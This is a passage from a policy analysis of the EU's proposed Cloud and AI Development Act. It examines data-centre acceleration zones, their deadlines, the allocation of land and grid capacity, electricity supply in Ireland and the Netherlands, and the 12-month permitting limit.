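These provisions can be read in at least two ways. The specific deadline in Article 10 may override the general rule in Article 48, making the zones due after six months. Alternatively, governments may have no obligation to act for a year, in which case every country without a zone on the first day of application would already be six months late. The second reading follows the wording of Article 48 more closely, since that article makes no exceptions. Under that reading, the Commission would struggle to take a government to court during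 the first year, and a government that wanted to wait would have a credible legal reason to do so.

The most likely explanation is a drafting mistake. The proposal has others, including two different articles numbered 44. Lawmakers could fix this one by making Article 10 apply from entry into force, much as the AI Act's bans applied earlier than most of its other rules. Or they could count the six months from the date of application, which in the example would move the deadline to 1 July 2029. The first fix would make the deadline a year earlier, but it would help developers only if the articles on permits and single information points also applied early. Otherwise, a zone designated in July 2028 would offer them nothing new under EU law until January 2029.

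It is unclear whether either institution has corrected the dates. *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom That Could Benefit Big Tech* (Wade, 2026) reports that Ireland is in charge of drafting the Council's position until the end of 2026 and has written revisions to the proposal. Wade objects that the Irish draft would make it easier for large American companies to qualify as "sovereign" suppliers, but doesn't mention the zone deadline. Public accounts of the report presented in Parliament on 11 November also focus on technological control.

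Even if the dates were consistent, the tasks would be in a strange order. Article 7 would give governments a year from entry into force to adopt a national cloud and AI strategy, which must include measures to support data-centre capacity, but they would have to designate the zones six months before that deadline. In the option the Commission assessed, governments would have based their choice of fast-track areas on a national data-centre strategy, which is a more sensible order.

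Six months is also very little time for a government to consult the network operators, analyse energy needs and negotiate with municipalities. Many governments would probably designate a zone on time and leave the difficult parts for later, which they could do because the proposal sets no deadline for issuing a zone's baseline permit. Counting the zones that have a baseline permit, a suitable local plan and a dated commitment from the network operator would therefore measure progress better than counting all designated zones.

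### Fair allocation and speculative reservation

Once a zone exists, companies will compete for the land and electricity in it. Under Article 11(2), governments would have to ensure that the "allocation and use of resources" is on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. They would also have to prevent speculative reservation and foreclosure (practices that shut competitors out) where these could impede effective competition or the zone's development or use.

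The Commission reports that large cloud providers buy land and reserve energy capacity without building data centres. They also lease large amounts of space in other operators' data centres before these are finished, leaving smaller European providers with what remains, on worse terms. Zone status could make hoarding land more attractive, because a fast permit makes a plot more valuable.

The proposal doesn't define "resources" or "speculative reservation", and Article 11 doesn't name an authority to enforce the rule or a penalty for breaking it. Each government would have to settle these points itself. That would be easiest on public land, where a lease could require the tenant to start building by a certain date or return the plot. On private land, the owner decides whom to sell to, so the government would need another tool, such as conditions on the baseline permit.

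Detecting a breach would also be difficult. Suppose a developer reserves 130 MW of grid capacity for a data centre with 100 MW of IT load (again an illustration). Three years later, it has opened one hall with 20 MW of IT load, which draws about 26 MW and leaves four-fifths of the reservation idle. The meter reading would not show whether the developer is holding the rest to keep a competitor out or sell the site at a profit, or is building in stages as customers sign up, which is how operators normally build large data centres.

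An authority could tell them apart more easily if it had asked for a construction schedule at the start. It could then check whether the developer had paid its deposits, applied for its remaining permits, ordered transformers and begun each phase on schedule. A company that missed several of these dates without a good reason would lose the unused share. Network operators hold much of the information, so the authority would need a legal right to see it. It would also need a legal right to know who ultimately owns each applicant, because one company could otherwise reserve most of a zone through five subsidiaries.

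An authority would need different evidence to detect discrimination. It could compare the price, waiting time and conditions offered to each applicant, and ask rejected applicants why they think they were rejected. Publishing the allocations would help, since competitors have the strongest incentive to spot an unfair one.

None of this would stop a hyperscaler from taking a whole zone and promptly building on it. Such a company isn't speculating, and a government that allocated plots in order of application may have treated all applicants alike. Whether the company had foreclosed the zone to competitors would depend on what other sites they could use. A government could limit the share that one company may hold, but a rule that favoured companies simply for being European-owned would be hard to reconcile with the "non-discriminatory" requirement.

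### The record of comparable schemes

Several EU countries already have their own ways of speeding up data-centre projects. France designates areas in advance, and in February 2025 its government presented 35 sites as suitable for data centres. Finland steers developers towards existing industrial areas. Some Spanish regions classify projects as being of strategic economic interest, Germany allows authorities to process several permits in parallel, and Denmark offers transparent planning procedures. The Commission believes such measures help to expand capacity in the short term but make rules across the EU more fragmented. This judgement is plausible, but it isn't a measurement, and it doesn't separate the effect of the sites from that of demand that was already rising.

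Britain's AI Growth Zones are a close equivalent outside the EU. The British government announced the policy in January 2025 and chose Culham, in Oxfordshire, as the first site, with plans to start at 100 MW and grow to 500 MW. Local authorities and companies could propose others. A year later there were five zones, in Oxfordshire, north-east England, north Wales, south Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. So a government can pick sites within months when local authorities and companies propose them. But the announced capacities were plans, and the pace of designation doesn't show that the zones speed up construction.

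The nearest legal precedent is a renewable energy directive that entered into force in November 2023. It required member states to designate renewables acceleration areas, where most onshore projects should get their permits within 12 months. Governments had until May 2025 to map the land they needed and until 21 February 2026 to designate the areas, 27 months after the directive entered into force. The Cloud and AI Development Act would give them six months to designate data centre acceleration zones.

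Governments had to write many of the directive's permitting rules into national law by 1 July 2024, but only Denmark reported on time that it had fully done so. In September 2024 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against the other 26 member states. These figures cover passing rules, not designating areas. A regulation would avoid the delay in passing rules because it applies directly, but the local work of choosing land would be much the same.

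Germany's approach to designating acceleration areas for renewables is a likely model for data centres. In 2024, a German law turned already designated wind-energy areas into acceleration areas. France could do something similar with its list of data-centre sites. Relabelling is quick, and the sites may be good ones, but it adds capacity only if the new status brings permits or power that the old one didn't.

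It is too early to judge the renewables areas by what developers have built in them. A wind farm takes years to plan and build, and by December 2026 less than ten months had passed since the deadline. Lawmakers are about to copy the method without yet knowing how well it works.

### Would zones create a two-speed system?

Connect Europe (2026), the association of Europe's large telecoms operators, supports the proposal and calls zones a potentially positive instrument. But it warns in its November position paper that if only projects in designated zones get faster procedures, the EU will have a "two-speed deployment framework" that leaves out useful projects. It also expects zones to benefit mainly established operators, because a few large companies would mobilise resources on a scale that smaller ones can't match.

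The difference in resources is large. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 alone, while the French provider OVHcloud invested €361 million in its entire 2025 financial year. Wade, who sides with campaigners against data-centre expansion, also worries that fast-tracking will serve the American companies that the EU wants to rely on less.

Connect Europe asks for simpler permits, one-stop shops and predictable timelines for all data-centre and edge projects, wherever they are. It wants several zones rather than one, and a clear statement in the law that zones can cover the renovation of existing data centres. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, already mentions "expansion and modernisation", but recitals don't create duties. The association also wants the rules on zones to cover edge nodes, and projects that reuse old telecoms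 sites to get the same support as projects in zones. Its members would gain directly from these changes because they own many of those sites, including telephone exchanges that they are converting into edge nodes.

There is still a reasonable case for concentrating effort in a few places. Planning offices have few people who understand data centres, and network operators can't reinforce every part of the grid at once. A government can prepare a few places properly, but if it promises speed everywhere, it may not deliver it at all. The baseline permit also depends on assessments of a particular area, so a government couldn't simply extend it to the whole country.

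That argument is much weaker for the single information point. Under the option the Commission assessed, a national facilitator would have guided every data-centre project through the authorisations. The proposal gives the right to such help only to projects in acceleration zones. Yet the Commission still wants operators throughout the EU to be able to get all their permits in less than 18 months by 2030. Projects outside the zones seem unlikely to meet that target with no new help and no new time limit. Their permits could even take longer if a planning office with a fixed number of staff puts zone applications first to meet the 12-month limit.

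Lawmakers could answer much of the objection by restoring the facilitator for all projects and keeping the baseline permit for the zones. The Commission would need to record permitting times separately inside and outside the zones to see whether a two-speed system was emerging. Its planned indicator, the average permitting time, could fall even while projects outside the zones waited longer.

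## Supplying the zones with electricity

Zone status would give a developer faster permits but wouldn't guarantee a supply of electricity. Recital 41 excludes grid connection permits from a zone's baseline permit, and the proposal sets no date by which a network operator has to supply power. Connection waits are 7 to 10 years in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, so a data centre there could be permitted, and even built, years before it had power.

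### How much electricity data centres use

The Commission estimates that the EU's data centres use 105 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, just under 4% of the EU's total of roughly 2,700 terawatt-hours. The share is much higher in some countries with large hubs. In Ireland it rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, according to the CRU, the Irish utilities regulator. EirGrid, which runs Ireland's high-voltage grid, forecasts that it will reach 31% in 2034, counting only data centres that already have a connection contract.

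Forecasts of data-centre electricity use in the EU differ widely. If data centres keep using as much electricity per megawatt of IT load as they do now, the Commission's central capacity forecast implies that they will use about 237 terawatt-hours in 2030. Tripling today's capacity would bring their use to 315 terawatt-hours, 210 more than now. That increase would be nearly twice what the Netherlands uses today. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency forecast much slower growth, with Europe's data centres using a little over 45 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2024. If network operators build for the Commission's forecast and demand follows the agency's, a lot of their equipment will be idle.

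### From application to energisation

The illustrative data centre with 100 MW of IT load needs 130 MW from the grid, which is too much for most local lines. In the Netherlands, users of around 100 MW or more typically connect to the transmission grid at 110 kilovolts or above, according to *Grid connection*, by the law firm Slaughter and May. In Ireland, EirGrid tells developers who need more than 50 MW of continuous power to look for connections above 110 kilovolts.

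The developer starts by applying for a maximum import capacity, the most power the site may draw at any moment. In Ireland, EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy* (2026) requires the developer to have a valid planning application and meet with EirGrid before applying. The developer then has to state how quickly its demand would rise, supply computer models of how the site reacts to disturbances on the grid, and pay a first instalment of €7,000. The paperwork might deter developers from reserving power speculatively, though the fee is too small to do so. McCann FitzGerald's *Storm in a DCCOPP* adds that a developer can accept a connection offer only once it has full planning permission and the deadline for challenging that permission in court has passed.

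In the network study that follows, engineers add the new load to a model of the grid and check whether the voltage stays stable and whether any line or transformer would overload, including when another one fails. EirGrid compares the results with its planning standards to decide whether an area is "constrained", according to its *Data Centre Technical Assessment* (2026). EirGrid takes about seven and a half months to prepare an offer if the power plants linked to the project already have their own connection offers, and up to 18 months if they have only just applied.

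If the grid has no room, the project waits in the connection queue until the operator has reinforced the network, which accounts for most of the delay. A new transmission line takes around ten years, more than half of it for permits, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU deal simplifies energy permits but raises security and heritage concerns* (2026). Some electrical equipment has delivery dates as late as 2032, according to flex-wiki's *European Grids Package COM2025-1005*, a summary of the Commission's analysis. Operators also have to switch off parts of the grid to work on them, and switching off many at once risks blackouts.

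The last step is energisation, when the operator switches on the connection. Demand then usually rises in stages over several years as the data centre fills up.

### Ireland asks data centres to bring their own power plants

Some years ago EirGrid told the industry that it could not offer new connection agreements in the Dublin region before 2028, according to Business Post's *New Dublin data centres barred from connecting to national grid*. The CRU replaced this de facto moratorium with a national policy on 12 December 2025.

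DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) sets out the conditions for new data centres from about 1 MW upwards. The developer must provide new generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can cover the site's whole maximum import capacity, and must offer that plant's output on the wholesale market. From about 10 MW upwards, the plant needs its own grid connection and meter, so the data centre pays network charges on everything it uses. New Irish renewable projects without state support must also supply at least 80% of the data centre's yearly demand within six years of energisation. If the generation falls short, the network operator can reduce the data centre's capacity. Data centres that comply are exempt from orders to cut demand in a system emergency.

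These conditions are demanding for the illustrative data centre. The rules count only the share of a plant's capacity that the system can rely on. If that share were 90%, the developer would need a plant of 130 ÷ 0.9 = 144 MW. At full load, 80% of the data centre's yearly use is 0.91 terawatt-hours. Generating that much from wind would take about 350 MW of new turbines running at an average of 30% of their capacity, although the other plant could then be somewhat smaller.

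The policy protects other customers from a shortage of generation, but it can't work in Dublin for now because a new data centre needs a generator and the local grid can't take one. When a short circuit happens, nearby generators feed current into the fault, and circuit breakers have to interrupt it. In Dublin, the potential fault currents are already so high that EirGrid can't add generators to the 110 and 220 kilovolt networks until it has built more 400 kilovolt lines. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) therefore treats the greater Dublin region as fully constrained.

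EirGrid sees room for 50 to 100 MW each around Galway, Limerick and Cork, but probably not until the mid-2030s because it has already scheduled so much other work at the substations. The illustrative 130 MW data centre would be too large for any of the three. EirGrid says the figures could be higher where renewable generation connects at the same point as the data centre. Developers have shown interest in 6 GW beyond the 2 GW already under contract, on an island with a peak demand of about 7.5 GW. The Irish government would struggle to find a site for an acceleration zone where new projects could get power before the Commission's tripling period ends in 2033.

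The policy may also change. In November 2026 the High Court began hearing a challenge from three environmental groups, which object that data centres could rely on fossil fuels (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy*, 2026). The CRU's lawyers denied that the regulator had breached climate law and said its primary role was to protect security of supply (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026). EirGrid warns developers that they apply at their own risk while the case is pending.

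Many of the required plants would probably burn gas, which would shift part of the supply problem to the gas network. According to the CRU's analysis, 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as six large power stations, and Ireland would struggle to source enough during extreme cold. On 7 September, The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026) described a plan to offer data centres cheaper gas if they accepted possible interruptions. Three weeks later, a parliamentary committee heard that the regulator had ruled out reduced gas prices, according to Ní Aodha's *Reduced gas prices for data centres ruled out by energy regulator* (2026).

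### The Netherlands ranks its queue by public need

In the Dutch queue for grid connections, Slaughter and May count about 14,000 applications to regional operators in 2025, for around 9 GW, and more than 200 to the national operator, TenneT, for around 38 GW. Connections in the most congested areas can take up to ten years. The 38 GW is about three times the IT load of all the EU's data centres, though it includes other kinds of large users. Developers will almost certainly never build all of it, but TenneT can't easily tell which projects are real.

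In congested areas, the Dutch regulator, ACM, has replaced the first-come, first-served rule with a priority list. Projects that free up grid capacity come first, followed by safety services and then basic needs such as housing, education and public transport. Data centres have no priority of their own and can qualify only by applying jointly with a priority organisation that would be the sole user of the capacity. Applicants without priority still wait in order of application, and in the area of the regional operator Enexis they will get an offer in 2027 if any capacity remains, according to Geldrop-Mierlo's municipal notice *New rules for allocating transmission capacity*.

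The ranking reflects how scarce power has become for everyone. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), the property developers' association Neprom says an impending freeze on new connections in Utrecht, Gelderland and Flevoland could threaten some 200,000 new homes. Data centres in a Dutch acceleration zone would still rank behind schools and housing estates under the grid rules, even though the government had declared the centres important enough for faster permits.

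The Netherlands is also developing a "use it or lose it" rule, which would let grid operators take back capacity that a customer consistently leaves unused. Governments need such a rule, among other tools, to limit speculative reservations in the zones.

### What the proposal would add

The proposal's binding rules on electricity supply are mainly in Article 10(2). Governments would have to analyse the energy needs of current and future zones, including the effect on greenhouse gas emissions, and identify the energy infrastructure the zones require. They would do this when designating a zone and review the analysis at least every three years. They would also have to ensure that network operators' development plans take "due account" of this analysis. Recital 38 lists further, non-binding measures.

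| Measure | Where it appears | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Energy analysis, reviewed at least every three years | Article 10(2)(a) | Binding "where appropriate" |
| Network plans that take account of the analysis | Article 10(2)(b) | Binding "where appropriate" |
| Grid investment ahead of demand | Article 10(2)(b) | A possibility to consider |
| Clear connection procedures and flexible connection agreements | Recital 38 | Not binding |
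| Fewer barriers to PPAs | Recital 38 | Not binding |

The words "where appropriate" let governments skip the analysis, though probably only in a few cases, since the article also requires it at least when they designate a zone. The bigger weakness is that an operator could take account of a zone's needs, decide that other work is more urgent, and build nothing for it.

The analysis would also come late for the aim of tripling capacity. EU law requires network operators to update their development plans at least every two years, so an analysis from mid-2028 might not enter a plan until 2030. If a zone needed a new transmission line, which usually takes ten years, it would be finished around 2040. A substation extension would be quicker, but data centres that open by 2033 will depend mostly on existing or already planned lines.

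Article 10(2) also refers to Article 51 of the Electricity Directive for the transmission operators' plans. The Commission's separate proposal on energy permits would delete Article 51 and add a new article on network development, according to BILL, a legislation tracker. If the final permitting directive does the same, lawmakers will need to update the reference in the Act.

The recital's requests on flexible connections and power purchase agreements (PPAs) add little to existing law. Under a 2024 reform of the EU electricity market, regulators already have to draw up a framework for flexible connection agreements in areas where the grid is short of capacity. Governments also have to remove unjustified barriers to PPAs. The recital would mainly remind regulators and governments to apply these rules in the zones.

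Recital 38 also mentions an "upcoming legal proposal to future-proof electricity bills", which should reward customers for using the grid efficiently. This could matter a great deal to data centres, because lower network charges outside peak hours would give them a reason to shift their demand. The proposal, which is separate from the European Grids Package, had not appeared when the Commission published the Act in June 2026, and it is unclear whether it has appeared since.

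### The European Grids Package and the move to "first ready"

The Commission presented the European Grids Package on 10 December 2025. CATF's *The next chapter for Europe's electricity grids* (2026) describes the package's two legislative proposals. One would revise the TEN-E Regulation on cross-border energy infrastructure, and the other would speed up permits for energy projects. The package also includes non-binding guidance on grid connections, which contains the reform that matters most to data centres.

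Most grid-connection queues have been first come, first served. A company choosing between five locations can therefore apply at all of them, and four of its applications will hold places for data centres it will not build. A competitor with land, permits and customers may have to wait behind them. The Commission recommends "first ready, first served" instead. Grid operators would publish milestones, and applicants would have to show that their projects were mature enough before reserving capacity. New Project Media's *European Commission recommends series of interconnection reforms* compares this to the recent overhaul of Britain's heavily oversubscribed queue.

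A readiness rule would make acceleration zones much more useful. A project in a zone that already had a suitable local plan and a baseline permit would reach the milestones sooner and move up the queue for power. Under first come, first served, the same project would get its permits quickly but wait just as long for power. Of the two reforms, only the zones would be compulsory.

Readiness rules have drawbacks too. They can require a developer to buy land and obtain permits before it knows whether it will get power, a risk that large companies can bear more easily than small ones. A project may also stall because banks won't finance it without a connection and the operator won't connect it without finance. Reordering the queue doesn't add any capacity, so it helps most where many of the applications are speculative and hardly at all where every project is real.

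Energy Storage Europe, an industry association, expects the change to speed up deployment, according to pv magazine's *European Commission publishes new grid rules and plans to accelerate interconnection projects* (2025). Its members would be among those to benefit, since developers can build batteries quickly. It is unclear how soon countries can follow the advice, because only 11 of the 27 member states have fully digitalised their connection procedures.

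According to the Council of the EU's *Grids package* (2026), Parliament and the Council reached provisional agreements on the permitting directive on 18 November 2026 and on the TEN-E revision on 2 December. Both institutions still have to formally endorse the permitting deal, after which governments will have 18 months to write it into national law. The directive would let governments treat grid projects as being of overriding public interest and count an authority's silence as approval at intermediate steps. Both changes could shorten the reinforcement stage, where permits take up much of the time.

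The permitting deal also limits grid connection procedures to three months, or six in justified cases, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on grid package* (2026). That limit appears to be for renewable energy, storage and recharging projects, so it may not cover data centres. Public accounts of the two deals mention no duty to adopt readiness-based queues, so each country will probably decide for itself whether to use them.

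### A firm connection or a flexible one

A firm connection entitles the customer to its full capacity at all times, except during faults. Grid operators therefore have to plan for the few hours a year when demand peaks, which leaves spare capacity on the lines for most of the year. A flexible connection agreement lets a data centre use that capacity sooner than it could get a firm connection, if it accepts limits when the grid is busy.

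Dutch operators offer three kinds of flexible grid access. One gives the customer power only when capacity is available, which the operator typically confirms a day ahead. Another provides power during fixed periods, such as nights. The most predictable kind, offered by TenneT, guarantees access for a minimum share of the time, typically around 85%, with advance notice of the hours when power is unavailable.

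The table applies two possible limits to the illustrative data centre, which draws 130 MW at full load and would use 1,138,800 megawatt-hours a year. The first limit is an assumption, and the second is the worst case under the Dutch 85% guarantee, where the site gets no power in the remaining hours.

| Connection | Electricity lost per year | Share of full-load use |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, 130 MW | none | 0% |
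| Flexible, cut to 65 MW for 120 hours | 65 × 120 = 7,800 MWh | 0.7% |
| Flexible, no power for 15% of the year (1,314 hours) | 130 × 1,314 = 170,820 MWh | 15% |

The two flexible connections differ so much that the word "flexible" isn't enough for a developer, who also needs to know how deep the cuts are, how long each one lasts and how much warning to expect.

Suppose the 120 hours came as 40 three-hour cuts. A battery that covered the missing 65 MW would have to store 65 × 3 = 195 megawatt-hours and, at an assumed €200 per kilowatt-hour, would cost €39 million. If customers paid an assumed €100 a month per kilowatt of IT load, the full data centre would bring in €120 million a year, so opening one year earlier would bring in revenue of about three times the battery's cost. That is a strong argument for accepting the limits in a hub with a ten-year queue.

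Batteries suit short power cuts. If the 85% connection left the site without power for 12 hours at a stretch, the battery would need 1,560 megawatt-hours, eight times as much. Recharging is also a problem, because a site drawing its full 130 MW has no spare power for the battery. The operator would have to run the servers a little below the limit for some hours afterwards.

On-site generators can run for as long as they have fuel. Most data centres have diesel generators for power cuts, but local environmental rules often restrict their use. Gas turbines could run longer, but Ireland's experience suggests that the gas network and the electricity grid may be under most strain in the same cold weather.

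The third choice is to reduce the computing itself. An operator can pause the training of an AI model for three hours or send some work to another region, but it can't do that with a hospital's records system. Slaughter and May note that a data centre with a single owner can reduce its computing more easily than one that rents space to many tenants, because the landlord doesn't control the tenants' servers and has promised them a certain level of service.

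### What studies of flexible data centres have tested

The best-known estimate comes from the United States. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, used hourly demand data for 22 large power systems. It calculated how much constant new load each system could carry if that load shrank whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the existing peak. The total across the systems was 76 GW if the new users gave up 0.25% of their maximum yearly consumption, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%. The average cut lasted about two hours.

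The milder flexible connection in the table, with a loss of 0.7%, falls within that range. But the Duke researchers compared total demand with total peaks and didn't model individual transmission lines. The American figures show that a whole power system can have few hours of real scarcity, but not how much demand Amsterdam and Dublin could add, because local lines and substations are the main bottleneck there.

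In a 2025 field trial in Phoenix, Arizona, software from Philip Colangelo and colleagues cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours during peak demand. It slowed or paused jobs that could wait and kept the others within agreed performance limits. In the illustration, a 25% cut would reduce the site's draw from 130 MW to 97.5 MW. The battery would then have to cover only the 32.5 MW above the 65 MW limit and could be half the size.

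The Phoenix result is encouraging, but 256 chips use well under 1 MW, and the researchers chose the mix of jobs. A data centre that mostly answers chatbot requests would have less work to postpone than one that trains models. Dutch grid operators have also had trouble persuading large electricity users in general to be flexible, according to IO+'s *Thousands of companies added to waiting list for power grid*. Companies with a firm connection gain little from giving part of it up. A data centre still in the queue has a much better reason to agree, so flexible terms seem more promising for new zones than for existing sites.

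Network operators also need data centres to reduce their demand in a controlled way. In Ireland, data centres have reacted to brief voltage disturbances by suddenly dropping much of their demand, which has upset the balance between supply and demand across the system. A zone with several large data centres could cause the same problem on a bigger scale, even if each had agreed to reduce demand on request.

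### What power purchase agreements can and can't do

A PPA gives a data centre a predictable electricity price for many years. The seller gets a steady income, which makes it easier to finance a new wind or solar farm. Under the Irish rules, a developer can meet the 80% requirement by signing PPAs with new renewable projects instead of building its own.

But a PPA is a contract to buy electricity and doesn't add grid capacity. A data centre in Frankfurt could sign one with a wind farm on the coast and still have to wait ten years for a connection. Most wind and solar PPAs also don't match the buyer's demand hour by hour, so on a still winter evening the data centre uses whatever other plants are producing. Fewer barriers to PPAs would therefore help with prices and the supply of clean electricity, and partly address the EESC's doubts about generation, but they would do little to shorten the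 wait for grid connections.

A developer can sometimes avoid part of the queue by connecting directly to a power plant through a private line. Dutch data-centre operators increasingly use such connections. Ireland was still developing legislation on private lines in May 2026.

### Who pays if the demand never arrives

A large customer normally pays for its own connection. Grid operators recover the cost of strengthening the wider grid through network charges, which regulators set and all users pay, usually over several decades. If an operator reinforces the grid for a zone and the data centres aren't built there, the other customers keep paying for the reinforcement.

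The single large zone in the earlier illustration has five data centres that need 650 MW in total. If the reinforcement cost €200 million, spreading it over 40 years would come to €5 million a year before interest. If only one data centre opened and paid in proportion to its capacity, it would cover €1 million a year. Everyone else would pay the remaining €4 million unless other customers moved in and used the capacity.

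Supporters of building early say a data centre takes a few years to build and a transmission line around ten, so a grid operator that waits for signed contracts will always be late. Spare capacity can also serve homes, factories and electric-car chargers, which are waiting in the same Dutch queue. Eurelectric (2026), the electricity industry's association, says annual investment in distribution grids alone has to double, to as much as €67 billion, to keep up with electrification and renewables. Its members would earn money from that investment, but the queues suggest the need is real.

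Dublin has benefited from early investment in the grid. In the 1980s Ireland built two 400 kilovolt lines from the Moneypoint power station in the west to Dublin. EirGrid credits these and other lines of that period with letting the country contract 2 GW of data centres without major reinforcement. Ireland didn't build the lines for data centres, and much of the benefit came decades later, so the example supports building a strong general-purpose grid more than it supports building for one forecast.

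One argument against building early is that demand forecasts vary widely and many announced projects are delayed or downsized. Customers also reserve more capacity than they use. Ireland's data centres were expected to use 9.4 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 1.07 GW, or little more than half of the 2 GW under contract. Some of the contracted sites are still growing or haven't opened, so the unused capacity isn't necessarily wasted, but the grid still has to keep room for all of it.

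The other objection is fairness. In the Irish parliamentary committee, the regulator was asked whether it was fair that households pay twice as much per unit of electricity as data centres. Large users pay less per unit partly because they connect at high voltage and use fewer local lines. Still, households would have good reason to object if they also had to pay for grid capacity that a technology company had requested and never used.

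Regulators can shift this risk to developers. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator required new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they requested, even if they used less, for up to 12 years. A similar rule in an EU zone would protect other customers and discourage speculative applications, but it would be harder on small providers, who can't be sure how quickly they will fill their data halls. Article 10(2) doesn't assign the cost, so national regulators would decide who pays.

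Grid operators could also obtain the permits and secure the land for a zone's connection immediately, but order the expensive equipment only once developers had paid deposits. Permits take up more than half the time needed for a transmission line, so this could shorten the data centres' wait for a connection by several years. If the data centres never came, customers would have paid for some planning work and perhaps an empty plot.

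## Granting permits within twelve months

Data-centre developers have to wait for permission to build as well as for electricity. Articles 12 and 13 of the proposal would limit the permit procedure in an acceleration zone to 12 months. In several EU countries, the environmental assessment alone can take longer than that today.

### How long permits take now

A large data centre usually needs three kinds of permission. The local plan has to allow a data centre on the site, and the design needs a building permit. Many projects also need an environmental impact assessment, a study of the likely effects that is open to public comment. The European Commission's impact assessment gives typical times for 12 member states, collected by the consultants who produced the capacity forecasts. The table shows the times for eight of these states, in months.

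| Country (main city) | Changing the local plan | Building permit | Environmental assessment | Total, including grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia (Tallinn) | up to 36 | 2–6 | 11–24 | 6–24 |
| France (Paris) | 12–18 or more | 3–18 | 13–32 | 24–60 |
| Germany (Frankfurt) | 12–24 | 6–18 | 16–38 | 24–84 |
| Italy (Milan) | 12–18 or more | 6–18 | 17–32 | 24–60 |
| Poland (Warsaw) | 3–9 or more | 2–6 | 11–24 | 24–45 |
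| Romania (Bucharest) | 12–24 or more | 6–12 | 11–24 | 18–36 |
| Spain (Madrid) | 6–12 | 3–12 | 11–24 | 12–48 |
| Sweden (Stockholm) | 12–24 | 2–3 | 6–24 | 24–48 or more |

The columns overlap, so they can't be added up. The consultants relied largely on law firms' guides, official websites and interviews, so the figures are rough ranges rather than measured averages.

The building permit is rarely the slowest part. In most of these countries, the authority can't issue it until the environmental assessment is finished. In Frankfurt, a developer first asks whether it needs an assessment, which takes one to two months. If it does, it spends 6 to 12 months preparing the report, a month on public consultation and 3 to 6 months waiting for approval. After approval, it applies for the building permit, which takes another 6 to 12 months for a straightforward project. The whole process takes 17 to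 33 months if the local plan doesn't have to change.

EU law doesn't require an assessment for every data centre, but most large ones need one under national thresholds. In Germany, France and Italy, backup generators trigger an assessment if they can burn fuel at a rate of more than 50 MW. The illustrative data centre with 100 MW of IT load draws 130 MW. To replace that supply, diesel generators that turned 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity would need 130 ÷ 0.4 = 325 MW of fuel, more than six times the threshold.

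The Commission's overall average is 32 months, but its impact assessment defines the figure in two ways: as the time taken to get all permits and the grid connection, and as the whole period from planning to operation, including construction. The second definition is hard to reconcile with grid waits of 7 to 10 years in the main hubs.

### What the government would do before anyone applies

Under Article 13, the government would carry out in advance the planning procedures and environmental assessments that can be done for each zone as a whole. It would then issue an aggregated baseline permit authorising data centres there. A developer would need further permits only for activities the baseline permit didn't cover.

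Several projects could then share one set of studies on soil, wildlife, flood risk and traffic, but officials would be assessing buildings nobody had designed yet. They would probably set limits on things like height, noise and water use, and assess the worst case within those limits. Developers whose designs fitted the limits would benefit, but one that needed more water would have to apply for an extra permit. Few designs would fit tight limits, while generous limits would require the government to show that the area could bear much greater effects, which opponents could challenge in court.

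One authority must also have the power to issue the single permit. In many countries, the municipality decides on buildings and a regional office decides on emissions or water. The regulation would apply directly, but governments might still have to change national law to specify who issues the baseline permit. Because there is no deadline for issuing it, a disagreement between two offices could leave a zone without a permit for years.

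### Which permits would stay outside

Article 13(2) excludes "installation-specific permits" from the baseline permit but doesn't list them. An emissions permit for backup generators is a fairly clear example, because the emissions depend on which engines the developer buys. Ireland, for instance, requires a greenhouse gas permit for generators above 20 MW.

It is less clear whether the baseline permit can replace building permits. A government can approve the construction of data centres across a zone, but fire exits and structural calculations are specific to each building. If a government treated every building permit as installation-specific, its baseline permit would be little more than a local plan with an environmental assessment attached. If it read "installation-specific" more narrowly, the baseline permit could replace most of the building permit as well. What the baseline permit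 covers may well differ between countries, even though the Commission wants to reduce such differences.

The exclusion of grid connection permits appears only in recital 41, and a recital can't add an exception to an article. But a grid connection serves one site, so its permit is probably installation-specific anyway.

Leaving out the grid weakens the European Commission's forecast of the time savings. The Commission expects a national coordinator to cut the average of 32 months by 6 months, and fast-track areas to cut it by another 8, leaving 18. Its explanation of the second saving includes a grid connection in 12 months, thanks to electrical capacity planned in advance, but the proposal doesn't guarantee that capacity. The estimates also come from interviews and a workshop with the industry, not from measured results in countries that already have such areas.

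### When the twelve months would begin

The 12-month limit would run only "from the moment a comprehensive application has been submitted". Article 13 doesn't define a comprehensive application or give the authority a deadline for accepting one. An overworked office could ask for another noise study and then a revised traffic plan before the 12 months began. The EU's Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024, which covers factories for clean-energy equipment, gives authorities 45 days to confirm that an application is complete or ask for what is missing.

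Developers would also do most of their own preparation before the twelve months begin. In the Frankfurt example, the steps after the environmental report take between 10 and 19 months. To meet the limit reliably, the authorities would have to handle the environmental approval and the building permit in parallel. That seems feasible because much of the present delay is waiting time. The Commission estimates that each authority spends about 80 staff days on a data-centre project.

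If permitting offices recorded only the date they accepted an application, they could report full compliance while developers waited two years. The date of the first submission and the number of requests for more information would show whether this was happening.

The limit is stricter than in the policy option the Commission assessed, under which permits in fast-track areas would have taken up to 18 months, not counting environmental assessments. Article 13 allows 12 months and makes no exception for those assessments. It also lets governments set shorter limits. Data centres in the zones would receive the status of highest national significance where national law provides for one, but other countries wouldn't have to create it.

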